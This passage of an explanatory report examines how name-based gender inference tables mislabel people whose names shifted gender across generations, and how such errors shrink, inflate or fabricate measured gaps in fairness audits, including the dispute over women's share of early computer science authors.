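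Only about 1% to 2% of the children had a name with at least a third of its bearers from each sex. That share had barely grown in 80 years, although Lieberson had expected to find that androgynous names had become much more common. Individual names became androgynous for a while and then were usually given mainly to one sex.

Lieberson and his coauthors borrowed a model that the economist Thomas Schelling had used to explain racial segregation in housing. In Schelling's model, a mixed neighborhood can become segregated even if most residents would accept some mixing. Once enough Black families have moved in, the white families who are least comfortable leave, which raises the Black share and prompts others to leave. Applied to names, it works like this:

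1. Parents start giving a boys' name to some girls.
2. The parents who most want a clearly male name stop choosing it for their sons.
3. The share of girls rises, which puts off more parents of boys.
4. The name becomes almost entirely female.

Under the model alone, girls' names could also tip towards boys. To explain why this rarely happens, the three sociologists argued that people with higher status have more to lose from being mistaken for people with lower status. If being male carries more status, a girl may gain from a boyish name, while a boy may lose from a girlish one. Among children of college-educated parents in Illinois in 1995, 8% of daughters and 3% of sons had one of 45 common androgynous names.

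Their most striking example was Kim. In 1953, Illinois parents gave the name to 153 boys and 90 girls. Kim Novak became a major film star the following year. The number of boys named Kim rose slightly for a year and then dropped sharply, and by 1957 the name went to 76 boys and 453 girls. The example fits the model, but it can't show whether parents of boys were reacting to the number of girls named Kim or to Novak herself.

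### Testing the explanation on later births

Data from Pennsylvania support the claim that names tend to shift from boys to girls. In *Feminization of Unisex Names from 1960 to 1990*, Barry and Harper found that names there tended to go from masculine to unisex to feminine. Their later study, *Unisex Names for Babies Born in Pennsylvania 1990–2010* (2014), counted babies at five-year intervals and treated the children of white and Black mothers separately. Among children of white mothers, six names changed from mostly male in 1990 to mostly female in 2010, and three changed from mostly female to mostly male. Among children of Black mothers, five names became mostly female and two became mostly male.

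But boys did not always abandon a name when girls took it up. These are the numbers for four names among children of white mothers:

| Name | Sex | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | Girls | 3 | 31 | 124 | 290 | 283 |
| | Boys | 16 | 64 | 125 | 149 | 133 |
| Avery | Girls | 10 | 13 | 53 | 150 | 236 |
| | Boys | 5 | 39 | 50 | 54 | 77 |
| Taylor | Girls | 211 | 763 | 593 | 254 | 177 |
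| | Boys | 126 | 141 | 60 | 30 | 22 |
| Ashton | Girls | 20 | 16 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| | Boys | 12 | 6 | 20 | 98 | 80 |

Taylor roughly fits the tipping model. The number of girls given the name more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number of boys fell by more than half over the next five years. Riley does not fit, because eight times as many boys received the name in 2010 as in 1990, even though its p(F) rose from 16% to 68% and fewer babies were born. Avery also became more popular for both sexes, and Ashton changed from mostly female to overwhelmingly male.

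*The stability of androgynous names* (2021) found that most androgynous names in national data for 1880 to 2016 rose and fell in popularity among boys and girls together, as Riley and Avery did. These names also stayed in use longer than names for one sex. The paper argues that conceptual errors made the earlier research unreliable, and that parents judge a name's gender mainly by its sound and spelling. On this account, Leslie and Ashley became girls' names because parents came to like a long "ee" at the end of a girl's name, not because parents avoided giving boys names that were becoming more common among girls.

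The change in taste probably explains many of the shifts. Half of the 30 names with the largest changes in FlowingData's list end in an "ee" sound, including Ashley, Kelly, Tracy and Courtney. The other half, including Taylor, Madison, Morgan and Lauren, need another explanation.

Mixed names have also become much more common since Lieberson's data ended. The sociologist Philip Cohen counted babies with names for which each sex made up at least 20% of the babies given the name. They accounted for barely 1.5% of births in 1971 but more than 5% in 2021, according to Semafor's *Americans are increasingly giving babies androgynous names* (2022). This increase is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of androgynous names. It doesn't prove that mixed names are now stable, because some may still be shifting from one sex to the other. Cohen, quoted in *The 2024 baby name statistics are available*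 (2025), noted that Emerson was one of the most common androgynous names in 2023 and had become 61% female a year later.

Names can shift toward girls overall if parents are more willing to give a boys' name to a daughter than a girls' name to a son, even if they don't stop using any names for boys. There is good evidence for this difference. Lieberson's figures for 1995 show it, and Semafor reports that the recent growth in mixed names came more from girls receiving traditional boys' names than the reverse. Tipping, in which parents stop giving a name to boys as it becomes common for girls, may have sped up the change for some names, such as Taylor, but it explains the overall shift poorly.

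If mixed names soon become mostly male or mostly female, auditors will be able to label most of them easily once they know roughly when a person was born. But if the names stay mixed for decades, as Riley and Avery may, auditors will still get many of them wrong even when they know the exact birth year.

### What share of people have these names

FlowingData's 3% is a share of names, and some names are far more common than others. Sidney accounted for about one birth in 2,000 in 1935, and Johnnie for about one in 2,800 in 1960. Ashley peaked in the 1990s at more than 50,000 girls a year, over 1% of all births.

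A rough estimate from Barry and Harper's counts is that about 0.5% of children born to white mothers in Pennsylvania in 1990 received one of the 15 unisex names whose majority gender changed at some point between 1990 and 2010. In 2010 the share was 2.2%. With the 17 unisex names that kept the same majority throughout, such as Jordan and Ryan, the shares were 3.3% in 1990 and 5.5% in 2010. These figures leave out names that had already finished changing by 1990, such as Leslie and Ashley. With those included, perhaps 5% to 10% of American-born adults of working age have a name that is mixed or has changed gender since 1930.

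Tables of first names will still label most people correctly, even though some names have changed gender. Nearly every Ashley who applies for a job today is a woman, and almost any table will label her female. Lieberson's team found that for the average child in their data, fewer than 3% of the children with the same name were of the other sex. An auditor who labelled each of those children by the majority sex for their name and birth year would get fewer than 3% of the labels wrong.

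Using a table for the wrong generation adds to those errors. Suppose 8% of a firm's applicants have mixed or shifting names, and an undated table mislabels one in eight of them. The table then mislabels 1% of all applicants because of these names. For comparison, Genderize.io mislabelled 4.6% of the scholars whom Lockhart and colleagues surveyed, counting errors from all causes.

Blevins and Mullen thought the Leslie problem was "not an especially pressing one" for people who work on contemporary subjects. That is reasonable when the group is close in age, such as recent graduates, and the table describes their generation. But a large employer may receive applications from people born anywhere between 1960 and 2008. A table of recent births will misclassify mostly the older applicants, and men more often than women.

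## How wrong labels change the measured gap

When a name table labels a man female, the auditor counts his result as a woman's. In a record audit, enough of these errors can shrink a real gap, inflate the number of women, or create a gap where none exists.

### Real gaps look smaller

Suppose again that a program passes 30% of women and 40% of men. Of the applicants labelled female, 95% are women, and of those labelled male, 97% are men. If the 5% of the group labelled female who are men pass at the usual rate for men, the pass rate of the whole group is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 40%, or 30.5%. In the group labelled male, the 3% who are women lower the pass rate from 40% to 39.7%. The measured gap is 9.2 percentage points, although the true gap is 10.

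The same calculation works for any pair of rates. Let a be the share of correct labels among people labelled female, and b the share among people labelled male:

- Pass rate of those labelled female = a × women's rate + (1 − a) × men's rate
- Pass rate of those labelled male = b × men's rate + (1 − b) × women's rate

Subtracting one from the other gives the shrinkage formula:

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

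In the example, a + b − 1 is 0.92. The formula also holds for averages such as prices, so if women really paid $200 more than men, the measured difference would be $184. An auditor who knows a and b can divide the measured gap by a + b − 1 to get the true gap.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* for training a program to treat two groups equally when some of the group labels are wrong. To keep the true gap under 5 points with labels as accurate as those in the example, a developer has to keep the measured gap under 4.6. When a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information about gender, and the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is. Wrong labels could reverse the gap only if people labelled female were less likely to be women than people labelled male, which no sensible name table would produce.

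Researchers who check labels by hand often publish the figures needed for a and b. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) compared its labelling method with an older one by Larivière and colleagues, using the same 2,351 authors. In *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, Kwiek (2026) checked Genderize.io's labels for a sample of highly cited scientists. The table shows the gap that would be measured with each set of labels if the true gap were 10 points.

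| Labels | a | b | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender differences in scientific careers* | 0.958 | 0.976 | 9.3 |
| Larivière and colleagues' method | 0.877 | 0.982 | 8.6 |
| Kwiek, all labels checked | 0.785 | 0.977 | 7.6 |
| Kwiek, only labels with a probability of 0.90 or more | 0.827 | 0.981 | 8.1 |

Kwiek's sample probably makes the labels look less accurate than they are in the full dataset, because it contained a larger share of uncertain names. Of the scientists Kwiek labelled, 83% have names with a probability of at least 0.99, compared with only about half of those in the sample, judging from the published percentages. Weighting each probability band by its share of the full dataset raises the overall agreement from 90% to about 96%.

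If wrong labels shrink the measured gap from 10 points to 9.2, the change makes no practical difference to most employers. In an audit of 400 women and 600 men, chance typically moves the measured gap by about three points, so the auditor could not tell the two figures apart. A lender with millions of loans could tell them apart, but the difference would seldom change its conclusion.

Wrong labels can do more damage when a company uses them to correct a gap than when it uses them to measure one. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its recruiter search. The algorithm reorders a list of candidates so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the underlying population. The researchers gave it labels with the error rates of five real inference tools, one of which guesses gender from names.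 The resulting rankings could be much closer to the original unfair list than to the ranking produced with correct labels. Some groups were at a disadvantage only after the correction.

The shrinkage formula assumes that a mislabelled man gets the same results as other men. That is reasonable if the program never receives names. But a recruiter who sees only the name Ashley on a résumé may take a male applicant for a woman and treat him as one. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that in résumé screening the relevant gender is the one a reader perceives from the name. If recruiters assign every name the same gender as the table does and treat applicants accordingly, the gap between applicants labelled female and those labelled male does not shrink. The gap between actual women and men is smaller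 than this, because some men suffer the bias against women and some women escape it.

### Small groups look larger

Labelling errors also change the apparent number of women. Let p be the true share of women in a group (not to be confused with p(F), which describes a name). Let s be the share of women labelled correctly and e the share of men labelled female. Then:

measured share of women = p·s + (1 − p)·e

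If 50 of a profession's 1,000 members are women, a table that correctly labels 95% of the women and 96% of the men will label about 47.5 women and 38 men as female. Women will then appear to be 8.55% of the profession, which is 71% more than their true share of 5%. The overestimate is this large, even though the table labels about 96% of members correctly, because men outnumber women 19 to 1, so a 4% error rate among men adds 38 false female labels in a profession with only 50 women.

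The count is correct when the number of men labelled female equals the number of women labelled male. This happens when the true share of women, p, equals e / (e + 1 − s), which is 44% in this example. The table overstates the share of women when the true share is below this value and understates it when the true share is above it.

The turning point depends on the tool. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey of scholars, Genderize.io mislabelled about 7% of women and 2% of men, which puts the turning point at about 22% women. Women made up well over 22% of the respondents, so the tool undercounted them. If its error rates stayed the same in a field with only 10% women, it would overcount them slightly, at 11.1%.

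Topaz and Sen (2016), in *Gender Representation on Journal Editorial Boards in the Mathematical Sciences*, measured this effect in a field with few women. They examined 13,067 positions on the boards of 435 journals, using Genderize.io for the clearest names and paying online workers to look up the other editors. About 97.5% of the resulting labels were correct, but only 89% of the people labelled women were women. Women's share was 9.9% based on the raw labels and 8.9% after Topaz and Sen's correction, a difference of about 130 positions.

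Near parity, the direction of the error is harder to predict. *Gender differences in research areas and topics* (2018) labelled the first authors of 285,619 papers, and 44.7% of the labels were female. After checking a random sample of American authors by hand, the researchers concluded that their method still overstated women's share.

A small share of women also makes shrinkage worse. In the profession with 5% women, only 56% of the people labelled female are women, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 5.5. If the same table had the same error rates in a profession with equal numbers of women and men, the gap would appear as 9.1. An auditor who takes a and b from another validation study can be badly wrong about shrinkage. The error rates among women and among men may carry over to a new group, but a and b also depend on the group's share of women.

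Wrong labels can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose the profession grows from 5% women to 20%, while the share of men labelled female falls from 4% to 1% because fewer of the younger men have names that the table lists as female. The measured share of women rises from 8.55% to 19.8%, an increase of 11.25 points, although the true increase is 15 points. If the error rate among men had stayed at 4%, the measured increase would have been 13.65 points, so most of the shortfall comes from the change in the error rate.

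Whether mislabeling matters depends mainly on how the fraction of men labeled as women, e, compares with the true share of women, p. If 40% of a firm's applicants are women and the table labels 1% of the men as women, those men add only 0.6 percentage points to the measured share of women. If 2% of the applicants are women, the same error rate adds about one point, which increases the measured share by about half.

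### A gap appears where there is none

So far, the assumption has been that mislabelled men have the same results as men in general. This assumption fails for names that changed gender, because the men a table mislabels tend to belong to a particular generation.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 women and 1,000 men applying in each of two age groups. Its program passes 40% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones, regardless of gender. The auditor uses a table that lists a few names as female that were boys' names when the older men were born, and so labels 5% of the older men female.

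| Applicants | Labelled female | Of whom passed | Labelled male | Of whom passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Younger men | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Older women | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 50 | 10 | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 2,050 | 610 (29.8%) | 1,950 | 590 (30.3%) |

Women and men each pass 30% of the time, but women appear to pass 0.5 points less often. The 50 men mislabelled as women pass at the older applicants' rate of 20%, which lowers the average for the group labelled as women. Without them, the group labelled as men is slightly younger, so its average rises. The shrinkage formula would predict a measured gap of zero here, because it assumes that mislabelled men pass at the average rate for all men.

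In a firm with equal groups like these, the false gap is about half the share of older men mislabelled, multiplied by the difference in outcome between the cohorts. With 5% mislabelled and a 20-point difference, the false gap is 0.5 points. Five percent is probably too high for most American firms, because few people have names that changed gender. At 1%, the false gap would be 0.1 points.

The false gap can also favor women. Suppose the auditor compares salaries instead, with younger employees earning $60,000 and older ones $100,000, again regardless of gender. The 50 older men raise the average of the group labelled female, so women appear to earn about $1,000 more than men. If women in the firm really earned $1,000 less, the errors would hide nearly all the gap.

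The false gap disappears if the two cohorts have the same outcomes, or if the table mislabels the same share of men in both. It also disappears if the table mislabels equal numbers of older women and older men, because the two groups then keep the same mix of ages. This is unlikely because American names have, on balance, shifted towards girls. Comparing applicants only with others of the same age removes the false gap in the example, since 20% of the older applicants pass under either label.

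A large dataset does not protect an auditor from this error. With 4,000 applicants, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 1.5 points, so an auditor would dismiss a false gap of 0.5 points as noise. With a million applicants, chance moves it by only about 0.1 points, and the same false gap would easily be statistically significant.

### Measurements from audits of race

The clearest published measurements of labeling errors that correlate with outcomes concern race. Auditors often infer race from surnames and neighborhoods, and a neighborhood can influence an outcome just as a birth cohort can.

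Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use an invented lender to explain the problem. The lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and no one in a poor one. Each neighborhood has 100 residents. One race makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood, and the other makes up 70% of the poor one. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points (70% against 30%). An auditor who labels all residents by the majority race of their neighborhood will measure a gap of 100 points, because every mislabelled person had the same outcome as most people of the race they were assigned.

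Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated this effect from shrinkage in more realistic data. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and gave each one the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and compared the premiums of Black and White voters in three ways:

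1. By the race that voters reported, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher.
2. To isolate shrinkage, the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported race and then regrouped the voters by inferred race. The gap fell to $1.71.
3. With the original premiums and inferred race, the gap was $3.42.

Shrinkage alone would have reduced the measured gap by about a third, but the errors were also related to premiums, which widened the gap by more than shrinkage narrowed it. The tool was more likely to assign people the race most common in their area, and premiums also varied by area. After adjusting for age, gender and local measures of income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by inferred race, so the inferred labels still overstated it by about 30%.

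This result is more likely in this dataset because ZIP code helped determine both the inferred race and the premium. First names are less closely tied to lending or hiring outcomes, so errors in inferred gender are unlikely to distort a gap as much. But Xin and colleagues note that the same mixing of groups occurs whenever an auditor infers a protected trait with systematic errors.

Labeling errors that are related to the outcome can also hide a gap. In North Carolina, the share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. With the most popular method based on surnames and addresses, the estimated difference was only 24.1 points, according to McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. They also point out that when an auditor assigns labels using a threshold, the error has no consistent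 direction. An auditor therefore cannot treat a measured gap as a minimum.

Names alone can cause the same problem. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) examined women whose race a tool misclassified because they had taken a husband's surname. These women differed politically from other women of their own racial group, so counting them in the wrong group changed the political averages of both groups.

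### What happens when auditors drop ambiguous names

Many auditors exclude ambiguous names. This usually makes the remaining labels more accurate, which reduces the shrinkage of the measured gap, but it also changes who is in the audit.

Dropping mixed names can still distort the gap when a name has changed gender over time. In the firm with 4,000 applicants, suppose the 50 mislabelled older men are all called Leslie, and so are 50 of the younger women. An auditor with a table that pools all birth years sees that the name is mixed and drops all 100 people. Of the 1,950 remaining women, 580 passed (29.7%), and of the 1,950 remaining men, 590 passed (30.3%). Every label is now correct, but women still appear to pass 0.5 points less often because dropping Leslie removed older men and younger women, which left the remaining men younger on average than the remaining women.

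Dropping names can also change the apparent share of women. *A gender equality paradox in academic publishing* (2020) gives a simplified example with 30 articles from Iran. Ten are by authors called Sava, a name that is 90% female, ten by authors called Rafat, which is 50% female, and ten by authors called Sayed, which is entirely male. The best estimate is that women wrote 14 of the articles, or 47%. An auditor who discards the articles by Rafats and labels every Sava female will count ten articles by women and ten by men, which puts the women's share at 50%.

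A measured trend can be misleading if fewer names go unlabelled over time. West and colleagues found that women's share of labelled authorships was 15.1% up to 1989 and 27.2% from 1990 onwards. They warned that some of the growth in women's share since the 1960s may have come from authors replacing initials with full first names, which made women easier to identify.

The women who remain in an audit may also be unusual. *Quantitative Evaluation of Gender Bias in Astronomical Publications from Citation Counts* (2016) compared citations of papers by women and by men. Women in the field tended to be younger and to publish less, so the researchers were less likely to identify their gender, and the women they did identify were probably more established than average. Judging by other features of the papers, the women in the sample should have received about 4% more citations than the men. The researchers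 thought this might partly reflect which women they had been able to label.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), an audit of how well language models recognize real people by name, had a similar problem with nationality. Among computer science faculty, the 252 people with men's names scored 0.085 higher on average than the 77 with women's names. The researchers had dropped the names that gender-guesser could not classify, including most Chinese and Korean ones. This left mostly people with Western names, and the models also tended to recognize people with East Asian names less well. The researchers therefore did not treat the 0.085 gap as a pure effect of gender.

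A stricter threshold can make such problems worse. Chen and colleagues inferred the race of about 17 million mortgage applicants from the makeup of their neighborhoods. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the measured racial gaps even more. The Black applicants who still had a label lived in the most heavily Black neighborhoods, where lenders approved fewer loans. The lower threshold did better partly because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

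*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) compared name-based gender labels for public transit riders in Washington, D.C., with the riders' survey answers and found that 94% of the labels were correct. A threshold above 90% would have improved accuracy but disproportionately excluded women and riders of color, so the researchers labelled each name by its majority gender instead.

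Dropping names does little harm if the people dropped resemble those who remain. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) could not label 32% of its 6.5 million authors. The researchers looked up the 238 people whom the software had left unlabelled among the most prolific authors at 25 leading institutions. Of these, 84% were men, compared with 85% of the labelled authors in the same group. The check covered only this elite group and did not compare the authors' outcomes.

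How missing labels relate to the outcomes matters more for a measured gap than whether women's share of the labelled group is stable. Kwiek found that women made up between 20.6% and 20.9% of labelled scientists at thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. This doesn't show that the missing labels were harmless, because the share of scientists without a label varied with how many years they had stayed among the most cited, one of the outcomes on which Kwiek compared women and men.

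## A disputed case: women among early computer scientists

The best-documented dispute over the Leslie problem concerns the history of computer science. One team inferred authors' gender across millions of papers using a name service that ignores dates, and estimated that women were about 20% of authors in the early 1950s. Thomas Misa, a historian of computing who identified many early authors individually, estimates about 2%. Misa's figure is almost certainly closer to the truth, but names that changed gender can explain only a small part of the difference.

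### Where the 20% comes from

Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship*, studied how women's share of authorship was changing and when it might reach parity. Their final version, published in 2021, covers 27.3 million authorships on 11.8 million computer science papers from 1940 to 2019 in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. About 24.1 million authorships had a usable first name after the researchers dropped initials and very rare names. Gender API returned a gender for 16.9 million, or 62% of all authorships.

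Wang and colleagues counted authors in fractions instead of applying a threshold. Gender API gave the name Taylor a female score of 55 out of 100, so every paper by a Taylor added 0.55 to the count of women and 0.45 to the count of men. Women's share in a given year was the sum of the female fractions divided by the number of labelled authorships. A name got the same fractions whether the paper appeared in 1950 or 2019.

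The researchers defined parity as a share of at least 45% and forecast when it would occur by fitting a curve to the shares from 1970 onwards. They assumed that growth would slow as the share approached a ceiling. Because that ceiling is unknown, they averaged the results for ceilings between 30% and 100%. The average forecast reached 45% in about 2124. The upper edge of the 95% confidence band reached it in 2065, and the lower edge did not reach it within the period they projected. They also found about 50,000 fewer collaborations a year between women and men than they would expect if authors chose coauthors regardless of gender.

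The forecast drew most of the attention. The New York Times covered an early version under the headline "The Gender Gap in Computer Science Research Won't Close for 100 Years", according to *Computer Science Gender Gap* (2019), a post on a theoretical computer science blog. The disputed 20% comes from a less prominent part of the final version, a graph of women's share in 19 fields over 80 years. Wang and colleagues gave no figure for the 1950s in the text and said only that women's representation in computer science had been relatively high in the middle of the century.

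### Misa's objection

Misa (2024), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias within Computer Science*, reads the graph as showing 20% or more women in the early 1950s, about ten times the share in other counts. José María Cavero and colleagues had found 1.8% for 1949 to 1954, and Misa 1.7% for 1950 to 1954. Even in the late 1960s, women earned fewer than 3% of American doctorates in computer science. The graph also shows unusually high shares for engineering and medicine in the 1950s, which suggests a problem with the method rather than something special about computing.

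Misa suspects that much of the problem lies in Gender API, which reflects how people use names today and so does not account for the net shift of American names towards girls. Two men named Leslie, Leslie Valiant and Leslie Lamport, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Gender API puts the chance that a Leslie is female at 92%, NamSor at 87% and Genderize.io at 77%. In 1941, the year Lamport was born, American parents gave the name to 1,557 boys and 505 girls, so 24% of the babies named Leslie were girls. Wang and colleagues also counted an author once for every paper, so at Gender API's rate, a man called Leslie with 100 papers adds 92 to the count of women.

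*Gender Bias in Big Data Analysis* (Misa, 2022) compares the output of Gender API, NamSor and Genderize.io with individual identifications of the same people. Misa drew about 10,000 authors from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, for the years 1950 to 1980. Using biographies, personal websites and other public sources, Misa identified between 80% and 100% of them, including the logician Hilary Putnam, a man whose first name now suggests a woman. This is a fairer test of the tools than comparing Misa's 1.7% with the 20%, since those two figures come from different collections of papers. Misa concludes that tools based on present-day names have probably inflated estimates of women in early computing. The amount of inflation depends on how many early authors had names like Leslie.

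### Can shifting names turn 2% into 20%?

The formula for the measured share of women shows how large the error would have to be. If women are 2% of authors and the tool counts every one of them correctly, then:

0.20 = 0.02 + 0.98 × e

This gives an e of about 0.18. A tool that assigns whole labels would have to label 18% of the men female, and one that assigns fractions would have to count the average man as 0.18 of a woman.

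The name Leslie accounts for very little of the 18 percentage points. About one in 800 American boys born in 1941 was named Leslie. If each of them counts as 0.92 of a woman, they add a little over 0.1 percentage points to the measured share of women. Adding 18 points would take about 160 boys' names that were as common as Leslie and changed as completely. Leslie was more popular among boys born earlier in the century, but even in 1902 it ranked only 85th, and most of the names above it, such as John and William, are still men's names.

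The JSTOR study by West and colleagues offers another way to estimate the limit. Only 2.4% of its authorships with full first names had a name too mixed in American records to label. If 2.4% of early computer scientists were men with such names, and Gender API counted all of them as women, the measured share of women would rise from 2% to 4.4%. The share could rise further, because the 2.4% excludes names like Ashley, which are almost entirely female in the pooled records, but few men had those names to begin with.

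The Leslie problem might double the apparent number of women in a field with very few. That would be a serious error for a historian, but it would not fully explain the graph, which is off by a factor of ten.

### Uncertain names counted in fractions

Counting uncertain names as fractions can cause a larger error, because the fractions come from the general population and are too high for a mostly male field. A reader of *Computer Science Gender Gap* calculated in a comment that if 10% of computer scientists are women, only about 12% of those called Taylor will be. Wang and colleagues' method counts each Taylor as 0.55 of a woman. In a field with 2% women, the right fraction for a Taylor would be about 0.02.

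The same thing happens on a smaller scale with names that are mostly male. A man whose name has a male score of 95 adds 0.05 to the count of women, and in a field with 49 men for every woman, these fractions can add up to more than the number of actual women. Wang and colleagues reported that Gender API's average confidence was around 95% for papers from 1970 to 2000. In their June 2019 version, which used fewer papers, it was about 90% for 1970. If those averages also held for men in the 1950s, a true share of 2% women would appear as 6.8% at 95% confidence or 11.6% at 90%. Some of the uncertainty comes from names that changed gender, so this error partly overlaps with the one Misa describes.

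Counting each person as a fraction, using the probability that their name belongs to a woman, works well when the name data match the people being counted. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, Misa (2021) tested this method on the 1949 membership list of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Misa added up the probabilities from Social Security counts for people born in 1925 and got 8.52% women, compared with 8.55% from a count by hand. All but three of the 160 men's names were at least 95% male in that year's births. Gender API's data come from many countries and from social media profiles, which probably makes its scores for ordinary men's names less clear-cut than scores based on birth records from the right decade.

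Wang and colleagues recognized the weakness. They wrote that they could get a more precise estimate by weighting each name's probabilities by the proportions of women and men among computer science authors. They didn't do so, perhaps because those proportions were what they were trying to measure.

### Foreign names, initials and the choice of papers

Foreign names cause some men to be counted as women and some women as men. Jean is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in France, and Andrea, Jan, Joan and Laurence also differ between countries. Wang and colleagues looked up each distinct name once, so an Andrea in Italy got the same score as an Andrea in the United States. This probably matters more for recent papers, because authors have become more international.

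Initials may matter more, because Wang and colleagues excluded authors who gave only initials, which raises women's share if men used initials more often. Their June 2019 version contains evidence of this from medicine. Medline, a database of biomedical papers, began to require full names in its records in 2002, and women's measured share dropped that year. The researchers concluded that journals without full names had inflated women's share before then, so they based their medical forecast only on later papers. The high 1950s share for medicine in the final version may have the same cause.

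A commenter on the 2019 blog post suspected the opposite, citing anecdotal evidence that many women in academia had used initials to hide their gender because journals were more likely to reject papers under their full names. The drop in the Medline data is stronger evidence because it appeared as soon as the naming rule changed. Early computing also had prominent men who went by initials. Misa had to add eight of them by hand in the trial with the 1949 list, including R. W. Hamming and M. V. Wilkes.

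The two sides may also have counted different people. The June 2019 version used 2.87 million papers from DBLP, from 1970 onward. The final version used four times as many papers, including many from outside DBLP, and sorted them by field using categories from Microsoft's academic database. Computer science hardly existed as a separate field in the 1950s, so its category could include papers from neighboring subjects with more women, and the true share of women in that collection might be above 2%. Among the 1948 ACM members whose first names are known, 7.6% were women, so a figure like 5% is possible under a broad definition of the field.

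The table below shows how each error would affect the estimated share if the true share were 2% or 5%. The assumptions deliberately favor the 20% figure.

| Assumption | Measured share if the true share is 2% | Measured share if the true share is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% of men have names that changed gender and count fully as women | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Half of the men, but none of the women, drop out because of initials | 3.9% | 9.5% |
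| Every name has a score of 95% for the right gender | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Every name has a score of 90% for the right gender | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Scores of 90%, and half of the men drop out because of initials | 13.1% | 17.6% |

Even with these assumptions, no single error produces 20%, although several combined come close if the true share was about 5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the figure, because Wang and colleagues plotted only years with more than 1,000 labelled authorships, enough to keep random variation to around one percentage point.

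Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Misa. They could probably settle the question by listing the names that added most to their count of women in the 1950s. If Leslie, Sidney and similar names topped the list, Misa's explanation would look much more plausible than the arithmetic suggests. If most were ordinary men's names that each added a few hundredths, those fractions would be the main cause.

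### Was women's share growing in the 1960s and 1970s?

The 1950s figure matters to historians because they disagree about how computing became so male. The historian Nathan Ensmenger and others argue that programming began as women's work, and that men took it over in the 1960s and 1970s as it became a profession. If women wrote 20% of papers in the early 1950s, their share must have fallen steeply by 1970, which would fit that account. Misa argues instead that women's share grew during those decades and began to fall only after the mid-1980s.

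Misa's later counts of authors support this. The 2024 study covers 7,456 authors in 13 of the ACM's special interest groups, which organize research on subjects such as graphics and operating systems. Misa looked up each name in Social Security records from 30 years before the author's paper appeared, and checked names such as Andrea and Jean individually. Women were 3.6% of authors in 1970, 12.4% in 1980, 15.1% in 1990 and 17.3% in 2000. The share varied widely between groups, and in the one for university computing centers, women were 45% of authors in 2000.

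The best evidence on the wider workforce comes from the 2021 study, which covers more than 50,000 people. Misa examined attendance and membership lists from six computer user groups, such as SHARE, for users of IBM machines. Women's share rose slowly in most of the groups and reached roughly 12% to 20% by the end of the 1970s. The exception was the group for users of Digital's computers, where women's share fell from 9.5% in 1968 to 8.2% in 1976. Committee reports often used "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Miss", so the result does not depend entirely on first names.

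These lists don't fully settle the argument. Few programmers wrote research papers, and employers may have been more willing to send men to meetings. Misa accepts that none of the groups, except possibly SHARE, comes close to a representative sample. The 1970 census found that women were 22.5% of the computing workforce, a higher share than in most of the groups. The result also depends on which jobs count as computing. In an industry survey that Misa cites, women's share of information technology jobs appeared to fall from 41% to 34.9% between 1996 and 2002. With data entry clerks and computer operators excluded, the share stayed at about 25%.

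There is still little evidence that women generally left computing before the 1980s. Data on authors, user groups and computer science graduates all suggest that women's share grew, and their share of the skilled workforce peaked at 38% in the mid-1980s. The 20% figure would be the main evidence of an earlier decline among authors, but it is too unreliable to outweigh the other data.

### Software engineering and foreign names

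Misa (2025), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering*, extended the work to 6,102 authors at the field's leading conference between 1976 and 2010. Women's share rose from under 10% to well over 20%. Misa again used Social Security records from 30 years before each paper. About a quarter of the names were not in those records.

The study also compares conferences held in different countries between 1982 and 1994. Women's median share was 11.7% at six meetings in the United States and London, compared with 19.7% at five meetings in Singapore, Tokyo, Melbourne, Nice and Sorrento. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Misa interprets it as evidence that women faced barriers at the American and British meetings.

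Foreign names could explain some of the difference. A table of American names would count Italian men called Andrea or Simone as women even with the right birth year, and meetings in Italy and France presumably attracted more authors with such names. Misa describes checking such names individually in the 2024 study but not in this one. To account for the whole eight points, the table would have to mislabel about one man in eleven at the international meetings, on top of any error rate at the other meetings. That seems too many, but a smaller effect is quite possible. Checking the men's names from Nice and Sorrento by hand would show how much of the difference is real.

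### What happens to the forecast

The 1950s figure does not directly affect Wang and colleagues' forecast, because they fitted the curve only to data from 1970 onwards. The way they counted names does affect it. Gender API's average confidence fell from about 95% before 2000 to 90% after 2005, which they attributed to a growing number of East Asian authors, whose names are harder to classify when written in Latin letters. In a mostly male field, lower confidence raises the count of women.

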